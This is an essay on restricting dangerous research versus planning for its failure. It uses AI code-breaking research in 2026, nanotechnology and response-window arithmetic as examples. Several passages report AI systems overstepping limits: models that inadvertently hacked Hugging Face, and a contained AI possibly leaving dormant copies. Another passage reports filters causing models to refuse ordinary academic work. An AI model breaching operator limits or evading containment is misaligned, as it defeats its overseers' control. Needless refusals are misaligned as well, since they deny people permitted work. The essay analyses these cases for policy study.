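# Planning for the Failure of a Dangerous Technology Without Restricting Research in Advance

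## What is the difference between restricting research and planning for its failure?

Preventive restriction and contingency planning are two ways for a society to deal with a technology it expects to be dangerous. Under preventive restriction, a government or other authority limits the research before any harm has occurred. Under contingency planning, the research goes ahead, and people plan what they will do if it leads to a disaster. The choice has come up over nuclear power, engineered viruses and molecular machines, and again over artificial intelligence (AI).

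In late 2026 the United States faced the question of whether to restrict research that could help to break encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their progress on such mathematics was much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results. Two days later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputes having asked for a pause.

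In public, the agency instead urged quickly replacing the vulnerable encryption with post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that rests on different mathematics and should withstand even quantum computers. Anthropic (2026) backed that call in a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies are moving up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are also restricting access to their cryptographic research, Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. But they defended the testing that had found the weaknesses, because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act".

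A pause protects people only until somebody finds the attack, while replacement still protects them afterwards if it was finished first. The two policies can also conflict, because a pause would stop some countermeasure research, which aims to build defences against a dangerous technology and may require researchers to handle the technology itself.

Replacing the old codes isn't strictly a contingency plan either, because it happens now, whether or not anyone ever breaks them. A contingency plan would be, for example, a list of systems that banks disconnect on the day someone publishes a working attack. Distinguishing these measures requires a few definitions.

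### Terms and tests

For a contingency planner, a technology fails when it causes serious harm. In the everyday sense, a research programme fails when it misses its goals, as when a drug doesn't work or a rocket never flies. A programme can meet its goals and still fail in the planner's sense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Building a model that can break into a technology company is rather impressive engineering, but the break-in was the kind of failure a contingency planner prepares for.

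A *preventive restriction* is a ban, moratorium, cap or licence rule that limits research before any harm has occurred. A *safeguard*, such as the walls and air filters of a sealed laboratory, makes an activity safer while it goes on. A *contingency plan* is a set of responses that people prepare in advance and carry out only if a specified failure occurs. The plan takes effect when its *trigger* occurs, which must be something people can observe or measure. For example, the trigger can be "the cooling water has fallen below this line" but not "the situation has become dangerous", because people will argue about whether it has.

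A *conditional restriction* is a limit on research that the parties agree on in advance and that binds them only once a trigger has occurred. OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful capabilities in that area. The limit applied to release rather than research, but as with a conditional restriction, it was triggered by a measurement.

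Three questions separate the four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Does it limit the activity or its consequences? | Does it take effect before or after a trigger? | Who bears the cost if nothing goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive restriction | The activity | Before | Researchers, and everyone who would have used the results |
| Safeguard | Mainly the consequences; the activity continues in a safer form | Before, and all the time | The operator, in money and slower work |
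| Contingency plan | The consequences | After, though the preparation comes before | Whoever pays for the preparation, often taxpayers |
| Conditional restriction | The activity | After | Almost nobody, beyond the cost of watching for the trigger |

Restricting research and planning for its failure lead to different losses if the technology turns out to be harmless. People tend to overlook this difference, which explains much of their disagreement. Lodge, in *The Public Management of Risk*, describes the precautionary principle, the usual legal argument for restricting a technology early, as a reversal of the burden of proof, under which nobody may pursue an activity until someone has shown that it does not cause the feared harm. Regulators who follow this principle will sometimes stop a harmless activity (a false positive), while those who wait for proof of danger will sometimes allow a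 harmful one (a false negative). When a ban turns out to be a false positive, the losers include people who will never know what they lost, such as patients who would have received a treatment that nobody developed. A needless contingency plan at least appears in a budget, where voters can complain about it.

If something does go wrong, the harm from having relied on response can fall on quite different people from those a restriction would have burdened. *The Transboundary Crisis*, an article on crisis management, gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, when the people who remained in New Orleans were the poor, the elderly and the sick. It doubts that they had the means to recover at all. A restriction may therefore seem much less burdensome to the people who would be nearest to the accident.

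### The two technologies

Advanced AI now mostly means large models that are trained on text, code and images and can carry out long tasks on their own. It is easier to show what such a model can do than how dangerous it is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also used it to find a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one that encrypts and decrypts with the same key). Neither result affects systems now in use. Planners worry about people misusing such a model and about the model acting on its own. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a *control incident*, an event in which an AI system takes significant uninstructed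 actions that breach its operator's limits.

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build products, and possibly self-copying machines, by placing molecules with atomic precision. It is a much narrower idea than the "nanotechnology" of sunscreens and coatings. It remains a proposal, though people have argued over its dangers since the 1980s. Most of the fear is about the copying, because a single escaped machine, unlike a spilled chemical, could multiply. If every machine builds one more in each round, one machine becomes about a thousand after ten rounds and about a billion after thirty.

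*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) mentions both technologies as possible sources of "unseen risk", where a small group sets off a disaster without knowing that it could. Nobody can write a contingency plan for a risk that is still unseen, but once someone has described the failure and roughly how it would unfold, it becomes an "accident risk" and planning can start.

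### How scholars have drawn the line

Days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) contrasted "anticipation" with "resilience" in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal *American Scientist*. Anticipation means trying to predict a danger and remove it before it does damage, while resilience means overcoming difficulties after they occur. Wildavsky wanted a balance, since relying on resilience alone would overload a society's capacity to respond. In energy policy, he thought resilience meant having a variety of power sources, with none so dominant that its loss would be ruinous. He wrote that he was not advocating nuclear power and objected only to a rule of "trial without error", which would forbid trying anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He would not have imposed that rule on solar or wind energy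 either. If nuclear power seemed likely to dominate the industry, he would want to limit it. The only purpose of that restriction would be resilience, so the two approaches already overlapped in 1979.

Nine years later Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, granted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that learning from error is usually the better strategy. Safety researchers still use the book's definition of resilience, which *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience* quotes: "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". Forbidding a drug until someone has proved it safe is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly invent treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience, as the essay *Carrying the Fire* explains in its account of the book. Katzman (1988) pointed out in a review of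 *Searching for Safety* that practitioners already made this distinction, with civil defence planners speaking of hazard mitigation and emergency response, and insurers of loss prevention and loss protection.

A contingency plan resembles resilience in its timing, because people carry it out after the harm has begun, but it is much closer to anticipation in what it requires people to know. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, write that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. A contingency planner can do without a good estimate of the probability but not without the other two, so the planner has to name the failure in advance. Resilience, as they describe it, requires none of this. It draws on general resources such as wealth, knowledge, organisation and communication, which people can apply to problems they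 did not foresee. For example, a fire drill is a contingency plan for fires, while a town whose people are healthy, solvent and know each other has resilience that will help it in a flood as well.

The geographer Ben Anderson's *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010) distinguishes the three approaches in its title. Precaution starts once people have identified a definite threat, even if the science is uncertain, and halts the process before the damage becomes irreversible. Anderson's examples include moratoriums on new technologies, so a preventive restriction counts as precaution. Preparedness deals with the aftermath of an event, through emergency planning and back-up systems, and does not try to stop the event itself. In British cities after the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, it included rest centres, evacuation points and anonymous industrial units where businesses kept spare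 communications equipment.

Pre-emption has no obvious place in Wildavsky's pair. It means acting before a threat has taken definite shape, by starting something new. Anderson lists pre-emptive war and, more relevant here, the creation of new viruses as part of infectious disease control, which is countermeasure research. Researchers make a version of the dangerous thing early to prepare for it, and may create a new danger by doing so. The AI companies' tests of their own models' code-breaking ability are somewhat similar, although the weaknesses they found were already in the mathematics.

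Anderson also differs from Wildavsky over what a planner needs to foresee. In preparedness, he argues, people work from a generic "as if" future. They rehearse one stand-in disaster to build abilities that would be useful in many. This falls about halfway between a contingency plan for a named failure and resilience against anything. In practice, plans vary in how specific they are. A plan for a leak of one particular virus specifies exactly when and how to respond, but it may be useless against the next virus. A plan for "a major incident" covers more events but is less specific about when to act and what to do.

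Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide things up by how far a disaster has got. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe, once begun, grows to a global scale. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in human extinction. Write *c* for the probability that the risk gets past prevention, *g* for the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* for the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

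p = c × g × e.

With invented figures of 10%, 20% and 5%, *p* is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, and halving *any* of the three brings it down to one in two thousand. A preventive restriction is meant to lower *c*, whereas a contingency plan targets *g*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put contingency plans in the response layer, and sensibly advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. How much a plan can achieve depends on the *response window*, the time between the start of a failure and the point after which nobody can contain it. A large asteroid strike leaves effectively no window, so in their terms *g* is close to 1 and money spent on response is wasted.

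They acknowledge leaving out interactions between the layers. One that matters a great deal for contingency planning is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk, or prevent less, because protection against the consequences exists. If a good plan halves *g* from 20% to 10%, but developers who feel safer let *c* double from 10% to 20%, the product stays the same.

These writers use the word "resilience" differently. For Cotton-Barratt and colleagues it is the last layer, the chance that some people survive and rebuild. Anderson treats it as something that planners build into cities as part of preparedness. Wildavsky uses it most broadly, to mean a general capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, including harm that nobody foresaw, and his sense is the most useful for comparing policies. The boundaries between the layers also "aren't crisp", as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede.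 Replacing the world's encryption, for example, could count as prevention, because an attack on codes that nobody uses any more is no catastrophe. It could also count as response, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include in that layer damage-limiting work that people do in advance.

### Five cases

A ban on self-copying machines is a preventive restriction by every test. It limits the activity, it takes effect before anything has happened, and if the machines would have been harmless, the people who wanted to build or use them lose out. It counts as precaution in Anderson's scheme and as prevention in that of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues.

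A sealed laboratory shows why "safeguard" needs to be a separate term. Wildavsky would call it anticipation and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call it prevention, which puts it in the same category as a ban. But a ban ends the experiment, while a sealed laboratory lets it continue at greater expense. Someone who opposes every ban can therefore support sealed laboratories without contradiction. Many debates go wrong because one side uses "prevention" to mean physical containment and the other takes it to mean a ban.

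A vaccine stockpile belongs with contingency plans because it restricts no one's research and doctors use it only after an outbreak. If no outbreak comes, taxpayers have paid for doses that expire unused. A stockpile is not a complete plan, since someone still has to decide what should trigger its release and who gets the first doses. It also protects only against specific diseases, and smallpox vaccine will not stop influenza. A factory that can switch from one vaccine to another within weeks is more useful against unexpected outbreaks, and it counts as resilience in Wildavsky's sense.

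A law that allows an emergency shutdown limits the activity, as a ban does, but only after a trigger, as a plan does. If the law states the trigger, it is a conditional restriction. If it leaves the timing to an official's judgement, it is a looser arrangement, and researchers have to guess what would prompt a shutdown. The burden when no shutdown is in effect is small but probably not zero, because developers must build systems that they can switch off, and investors will account for the chance of a shutdown.

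The rule that no reactor may run without an approved evacuation plan is odder still, because it combines two measures. The evacuation plan is a contingency plan, which deals with consequences and is put into effect only if radiation escapes. The requirement to have one is a licence condition, which limits the activity before any accident and imposes costs on the operator from the first day. How restrictive the requirement is depends on the reactor's location. The operator pays only for some paperwork and a regular drill if the roads can carry everyone away in time, but if they can't, no accurate plan will be approved and the reactor can't run.

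## Why prefer planning to restriction, and when does the argument fail?

People who would let research proceed and plan for its failure usually give four reasons. Nobody can predict the dangers of a new technology well enough to restrict the right things. A restriction has drawbacks from the first day, whether or not the danger is real. People make technologies safe by using them and correcting what goes wrong, an argument Wildavsky made against "trial without error". And when one country bans a line of research, the work moves to another. Each reason holds for only some technologies, so the argument is much stronger for car exhausts, say, than for an engineered virus.

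### Nobody can predict the dangers well

Since about 1970, governments have systematically tried to foresee technological harm through technology assessment and environmental impact assessment. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that these assessments have rarely helped anyone make rational decisions in advance. They drifted towards easier questions or became mere procedure. Bad forecasts lead to bad restrictions. For example, a regulator trying to restrict dangerous AI in 2016 might well have chosen game-playing systems, which were the most impressive AI that year, and ignored programs that predict the next word of a text. Today's most capable models descend from those programs.

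One can answer that ignorance is a reason for caution, since someone who doesn't know whether the ice will hold should stay off it. The precautionary principle rests on much the same intuition. In 2005 the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that the principle fails in both its strong and weak versions. A strong version forbids any activity that might lead to a catastrophe, however thin the evidence, but stopping the activity might also lead to one. Suppose a government is considering a ban on research with engineered viruses. The research might start a pandemic, and the ban might leave the world without a vaccine against a natural one. The principle forbids both, so it doesn't help the government decide.

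Weak versions of the precautionary principle avoid the contradiction. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. Clarke objects that weak versions don't seem strong enough to support restrictions on future technologies. Because the Rio measures must be cost-effective, regulators still have to weigh costs against benefits.

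Clarke's argument works against any rule that treats all possible catastrophes alike, but not against a regulator who compares the two catastrophes and finds one far more probable or far harder to reverse. If the virus research had almost no chance of yielding a vaccine, the ban would be easy to defend. So the argument rules out banning a technology without estimating anything, and leaves particular restrictions to be argued on their merits.

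If the dangers really are unpredictable, that also weakens the case for contingency planning, because the plan will probably be for the wrong failure. Unpredictability instead supports resilience in Wildavsky's sense, the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear.

The premise is also less general than it sounds, because a new technology can do harm in familiar ways. Regulators may not understand a new factory process, for example, but the chemistry of its smoke is ordinary. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that most of the big successes in managing environmental and safety risks over about forty years were of this kind. It finds that risks are harder to manage when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology consists of broad and ill-defined capabilities. All three conditions probably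 apply to AI.

### A restriction costs something from the first day

A ban takes away the benefits of research immediately, even though the disaster it is meant to prevent might never have happened. The cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) describes an example in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. In December 2026 Anthropic banned customers from using its models to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expects the new filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that they may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and parts of number theory. Almost all customers will lose nothing, but a number theorist may lose a very good research tool. Grubbs has heard from colleagues that frontier models now refuse ordinary academic work that they would readily have helped with weeks earlier.

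The loss from restricting research is hard to call certain when nobody knows how large it is. The benefits of a technology that doesn't exist yet are as hypothetical as its harms, and a delay loses only what people would have gained in the meantime. The benefits may also get more weight in politics than they deserve. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be expected, immediate and easy to allocate to private owners, while the harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and shared. For example, a company that hopes to sell a new treatment knows what a ban would cost it and can hire a lobbyist to oppose the ban.

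An accident can also destroy more of the benefits than a restriction would have. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, cites nuclear power as a warning, saying that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the industry for decades. Someone who wants the technology to flourish therefore has a selfish reason to accept some precautions. The reply is that this favours precautions that sacrifice few of the benefits, whether they are restrictions or plans, and that a moratorium on a general-purpose technology sacrifices about as much as any precaution could. A narrow rule, like one against growing a particular virus, may sacrifice so little that the loss of benefits is hardly an argument against it.

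### People learn safety by trial

Cryptography is close to an ideal case for planning over restriction. Mathematicians can't prove outright that the ciphers in everyday use are secure, so they publish a design, attack it for years and trust it if it survives. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their testing as part of this tradition. The attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July 2026 did the public almost no harm, because HAWK was still under consideration as a standard. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since the world was still choosing its new codes. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that the candidate codes depend on.

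Car exhausts fit the pattern less well, because countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that supporters of such controls often fail once or twice, then win as the damage becomes more obvious and engineers show that cleaner machines are affordable. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can recover from the delay. Trial and error does not work for failures that allow no second attempt.

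Even when a society survives its mistakes, it may learn too late to act on them. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, people could control it fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it and will resist control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on a similar problem in fisheries, where nobody is sure how large a catch the stock can sustain. Those who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate, and the fleet overfishes despite laws meant to prevent it.

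Supporters of restriction can cite the dilemma as a reason to act while they still can, and opponents can cite it as a reason to distrust any rule written before people know what they are regulating. But the dilemma does not always hold, because industrial countries have controlled many risks fairly well. Civil aviation is the clearest example. Its accidents have complicated causes that are hard to foresee, but engineers can build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations operate standard designs and share what they learn.

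*Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists risks from scientific research, as opposed to deployed products, among those that societies have managed more easily. This finding counts against the claim that restrictions on research can't work. Research usually has fewer participants than an industry and fewer customers who would miss it.

A contingency plan avoids part of the dilemma. People can agree on it early, when few of them have much to lose, and carry it out later, when they know more. But groups that have since gained a stake in the technology can still dispute whether the trigger has occurred, or let the plan become outdated.

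### Banned research moves elsewhere

Opponents of the NSA's reported pause rely heavily on the argument that the research would move abroad. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans may not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If only the Americans pause, two months would use up about two thirds of such a lead.

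Restrictions can cause researchers to move, as well as projects. Grubbs expects some American cryptographers to leave for European universities and some of the best foreign students never to come to the United States. Others would join the AI companies and work in secret, so their research would continue in the United States but outsiders could no longer check it.

How far a ban displaces research depends on what the research needs. Proving a theorem takes a mathematician and perhaps a computer, and software crosses borders easily. In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes a huge number of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and inspectors could in principle count them. A ban on training large models might therefore hold where a ban on proving a theorem would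 not, if all the countries with the chips joined.

The premise also leaves out theft. A ban can drive research abroad, but if a country permits the research, a rival can steal the results, which VandeHei reported as one of the fears among intelligence officials. And a restriction that only delays a discovery may still be worthwhile if somebody uses the delay, for example if banks spend two months replacing their codes.

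### The arithmetic of preventing and limiting a loss

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which is spending that lowers the probability of a loss (such as a lock to prevent burglary), from self-insurance, which is spending that lowers the size of a loss (such as a sprinkler to limit fire damage). This distinction makes it possible to compare the two policies, since a preventive restriction is self-protection by a whole society and a contingency plan is self-insurance.

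Write *B* for the benefit of the technology, *C* for the cost of the policy, *p* for the probability of a disaster and *L* for the loss it would cause. The expected value is

B − C − pL.

Suppose that *B* is 100 and *L* is 500, in arbitrary units, and that *p* is 10%. If nobody does anything, the expected value is 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50. A restriction that subtracts 30 and cuts *p* to 4% gives 100 − 30 − 0.04 × 500 = 50, the same as doing nothing. A plan that subtracts 5 and cuts *L* to 200 gives 100 − 5 − 0.1 × 200 = 75, which is 25 better than either. Adding the restriction to the plan lowers the value to 57, because the plan leaves less loss for the restriction to prevent.

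Now make the disaster ten times as large, and let the plan save only 100 of the 5,000.

| Policy | L = 500, and the plan saves 300 | L = 5,000, and the plan saves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 50 | −400 |
| Restriction | 50 | −130 |
| Plan | 75 | −395 |
| Restriction and plan together | 57 | −131 |
| Giving up the technology | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of restriction and plan reverses because the plan can no longer cut the loss by 60%. The larger loss alone would not reverse it. In the first case, the restriction cut the probability by 60% and the plan cut the loss by 60%, so both removed the same share of the expected loss, and the plan won because it cost 25 less. If the plan could also cut a loss of 5,000 by 60%, to 2,000, it would give −105 and still beat the restriction by 25.

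The plan fails in the second case because its effect doesn't grow with the disaster. A town with one fire engine can save about one house, whether two are burning or two hundred. So people who argue for a restriction by describing how terrible the catastrophe would be also need to show that it would overwhelm the response. In the bottom row of the table, where the loss is 5,000, every policy that keeps the technology has a negative value. Society would then do best to give the technology up, if it could be sure that nobody else would build it.

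The same figures show that a restriction weakened by displacement can be worse than doing nothing when the danger is moderate, but still better than planning when it is enormous. Suppose that half of the restriction's effect is lost because research moves abroad, so that *p* falls only to 7%. In the first case the restriction is then worth 35, which is less than doing nothing. In the second, where the loss is 5,000, it is worth −280, which is still far better than the plan. It beats the plan in that case as long as it brings *p* below 9.3%.

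The inputs are very hard to measure. The cost of the plan is the easiest, because it has to be budgeted. There is no record from which to estimate *p* for a disaster that has never happened. *L* may include the lives of people not yet born, and *B* includes inventions that nobody has made. The ranking depends on how far a restriction lowers *p* and how far a plan lowers *L*, which are among the most uncertain quantities. The first depends on what rivals do, and a planner can't be sure of the second until a disaster has tested the plan.

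Expected value counts a 10% chance of losing 5,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 500, which is a poor rule for a society that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger. The example also assumes that *p* and *L* stay the same however much people learn from experience. This understates the case for proceeding by trial, at least while the trials are small.

### Who takes which side on AI

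*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for resilience. They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around an invention even when it improves quickly. That would leave time to notice harm and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk and oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning rules that restrict powerful models to a few developers. They think such rules would be hard to enforce and would leave the world fragile, because so much would depend on those developers. They would rather put defences against misuse downstream of the model, for example in filters that catch fraudulent emails.

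The encryption discoveries partly support the case for downstream defences, since replacing the world's codes is one. But the discoveries also show that slow adoption isn't always reassuring, because an attacker with a working method doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The NSA called for an immediate transition to new codes.

CNAS also opposes heavy regulation, but is more worried about responding too late. It calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many risks from AI, because defences take time to develop. It wants the US government to monitor what AI can do, be able to change its policies quickly and be ready to contain an incident. Its recommendations include contingency planning for particular scenarios, regular exercises with companies, and reviews after each incident to improve the next response. CNAS would also keep some regulation in reserve,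 by having officials work out in advance how to make information-sharing and testing for dangerous capabilities compulsory in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants to stop the research before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Members would also monitor large collections of AI chips and restrict research that could make the limits useless. The draft covers chips and requires China's participation to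 keep the research from moving elsewhere.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national version, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in a report titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). To come early enough, a ban on precursors has to cover systems that people already use, and the more of those it covers, the more benefits are lost. A US law also can't bind a Chinese laboratory, so on its own the bill is more likely than MIRI's treaty to shift development to other countries.

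Much of this disagreement is about facts. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. If so, *L* is as large as it can be and a plan saves nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on such an event, and they expect most harms to arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. If either side accepted the other's view of the facts, it would have little reason to keep its own policy.

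### The dispute over code-breaking research

It is not settled whether the cryptography pause of late 2026 took place as reported. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, according to one of them, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. Three days later, the agency denied that it was slowing technology, in a statement about protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

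Geo News also reports what the agency was considering next. AI industry researchers would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would find it harder to get help breaking codes. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The joint statement describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models so that the models won't help develop new attacks. These measures limit who learns about an attack or can build one. In principle, the companies' own researchers could keep looking for weaknesses, though safeguards on internal models may hinder them.

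The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who received the 2012 Turing Award, had made a similar argument the day before in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser welcomes coordination with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to fix a deployed system, but distinguishes caution about announcing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people gain confidence in a code when it withstands attack, and that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest declared in the article.

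Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack. Grubbs grants that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that restrictions would hamper the engineers who have to judge which systems are vulnerable and design replacements. Large companies could probably negotiate exceptions that start-ups could not.

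Some industry leaders supported government control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption is a special case and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. Grubbs reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

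Goldwasser's distinction is sound, but it doesn't cover the risk that a secret discovery will leak. A company that finds an attack and tells only the government has still created something worth stealing. The companies say that they have tightened security around their most capable models, and their main disagreement with the officials who wanted a pause is over whether that is enough. A later response also can't protect encrypted messages that a rival has been recording for years. A working attack will let the rival read them, however quickly everyone changes codes afterwards.

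It would help to treat attacks on old and new codes differently. Once the world has decided to abandon a code, further attacks on it are of limited use to defenders, who already know they must move, though knowing more about how weak it is would help them decide which systems to move first. The same attacks could be extremely useful to a thief. Pausing research on them would do little harm, and each month of the pause would allow more systems to be moved. Attacks on the replacement codes are most valuable to defenders before everyone has moved, while the design is still easy to change, as it was with HAWK. Pausing that research would risk moving the world's banks onto a code with an undiscovered flaw. Anthropic's new safeguards cover attacks on both today's standard algorithms and their post-quantum replacements.

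## Is there time to respond once something has gone wrong?

A contingency plan can contain a failure only if people detect it, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the response window closes:

detection time + decision time + action time < response window.

The time taken to detect a failure adds to the time taken to respond, so an excellent fire brigade is of little use to a house whose smoke alarm has a flat battery. The time available to respond can be almost any length. For encrypted messages that a rival has already recorded, it ended when the rival made the copies. For a harm that spreads, it depends mostly on how fast the harm grows.

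### How long the window lasts

The simplest case to calculate is a harm that doubles at regular intervals, as a computer worm or a new epidemic roughly does at first. Write *N*₀ for its size at the start and *d* for the time it takes to double. After a time *t* its size is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

Write *N*∗ for the size at which nobody can contain it any more. For a worm, this might be the number of infected computers at which it spreads faster than technicians can clean them. The window *W* ends when the harm reaches that size, so N∗ = N₀ × 2^(W/d). Dividing by *N*₀ and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives

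W = d × log₂(N∗/N₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two sizes. Growth from 1 to 1,000,000 takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The window therefore lasts about 20 days if the harm doubles every day and about 20 hours if it doubles every hour.

Detection usually comes some way into the window. The time that remains depends on how large the harm has become by then.

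| Size at detection | Share of the uncontainable size | Time left if *d* is a day | Time left if *d* is an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 20 days | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 days | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6.6 days | 6.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.3 days | 3.3 hours |

When the harm reaches 1,000, it is still only a thousandth of the size at which it can't be contained, but half the time to respond has passed. Suppose officials need three days to decide and four to act. If the harm doubles daily, they have three days to spare when they detect it at 1,000, but are a few hours too late when they detect it at 10,000. If it doubles hourly, they are too late even if they notice it at once.

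Extra capacity to respond adds surprisingly little time. Raising *N*∗ a thousandfold, to a billion, adds only ten doublings, or ten days if *d* is a day. Detecting the harm at 1 instead of 1,000 adds the same ten days, probably for much less money, and a measure that halves the speed of growth adds twenty. An incomplete clean-up also gains little time, because growth resumes from whatever is left. If responders destroy 99.9% of a million infected programs, the remaining 1,000 will reach a million again in ten doublings.

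Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a contained AI system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. If people relax the containment before removing the threat, they are back where they started.

The formula can also be used to check frightening scenarios. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford, quotes a scenario by the American judge Richard Posner. A terrorist infects several thousand air travellers with engineered smallpox, each victim infects five or six others in the 12 to 14 days before symptoms appear, and within a month more than 100 million people have the disease. If "several thousand" means 5,000, reaching 100 million takes about 14 doublings, or one every two days. But if each victim needed a full 12 days to infect the next five or six, the doubling time would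 be about five days, and the total after a month would be a few hundred thousand. That would still be a terrible epidemic, but there would be more than twice as long to respond.

Many harms don't double steadily. An oil leak may add about the same amount every day, so when it reaches a thousandth of the uncontainable size, only about a thousandth of the window has gone. Other harms grow in steps. A hacker might hold one computer for weeks, then gain ten thousand in a minute through a supplier they all share, and planners couldn't predict that jump from an average doubling time. Growth can also limit itself, and the harm may then never reach *N*∗. An epidemic can run out of people to infect, and self-copying machines can run short of material or energy (Robert Freitas calculated such limits for molecular machines in 2000). Self-limiting and unlimited growth look almost the same early on, when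 planners most need to tell them apart.

### Delays in 2026

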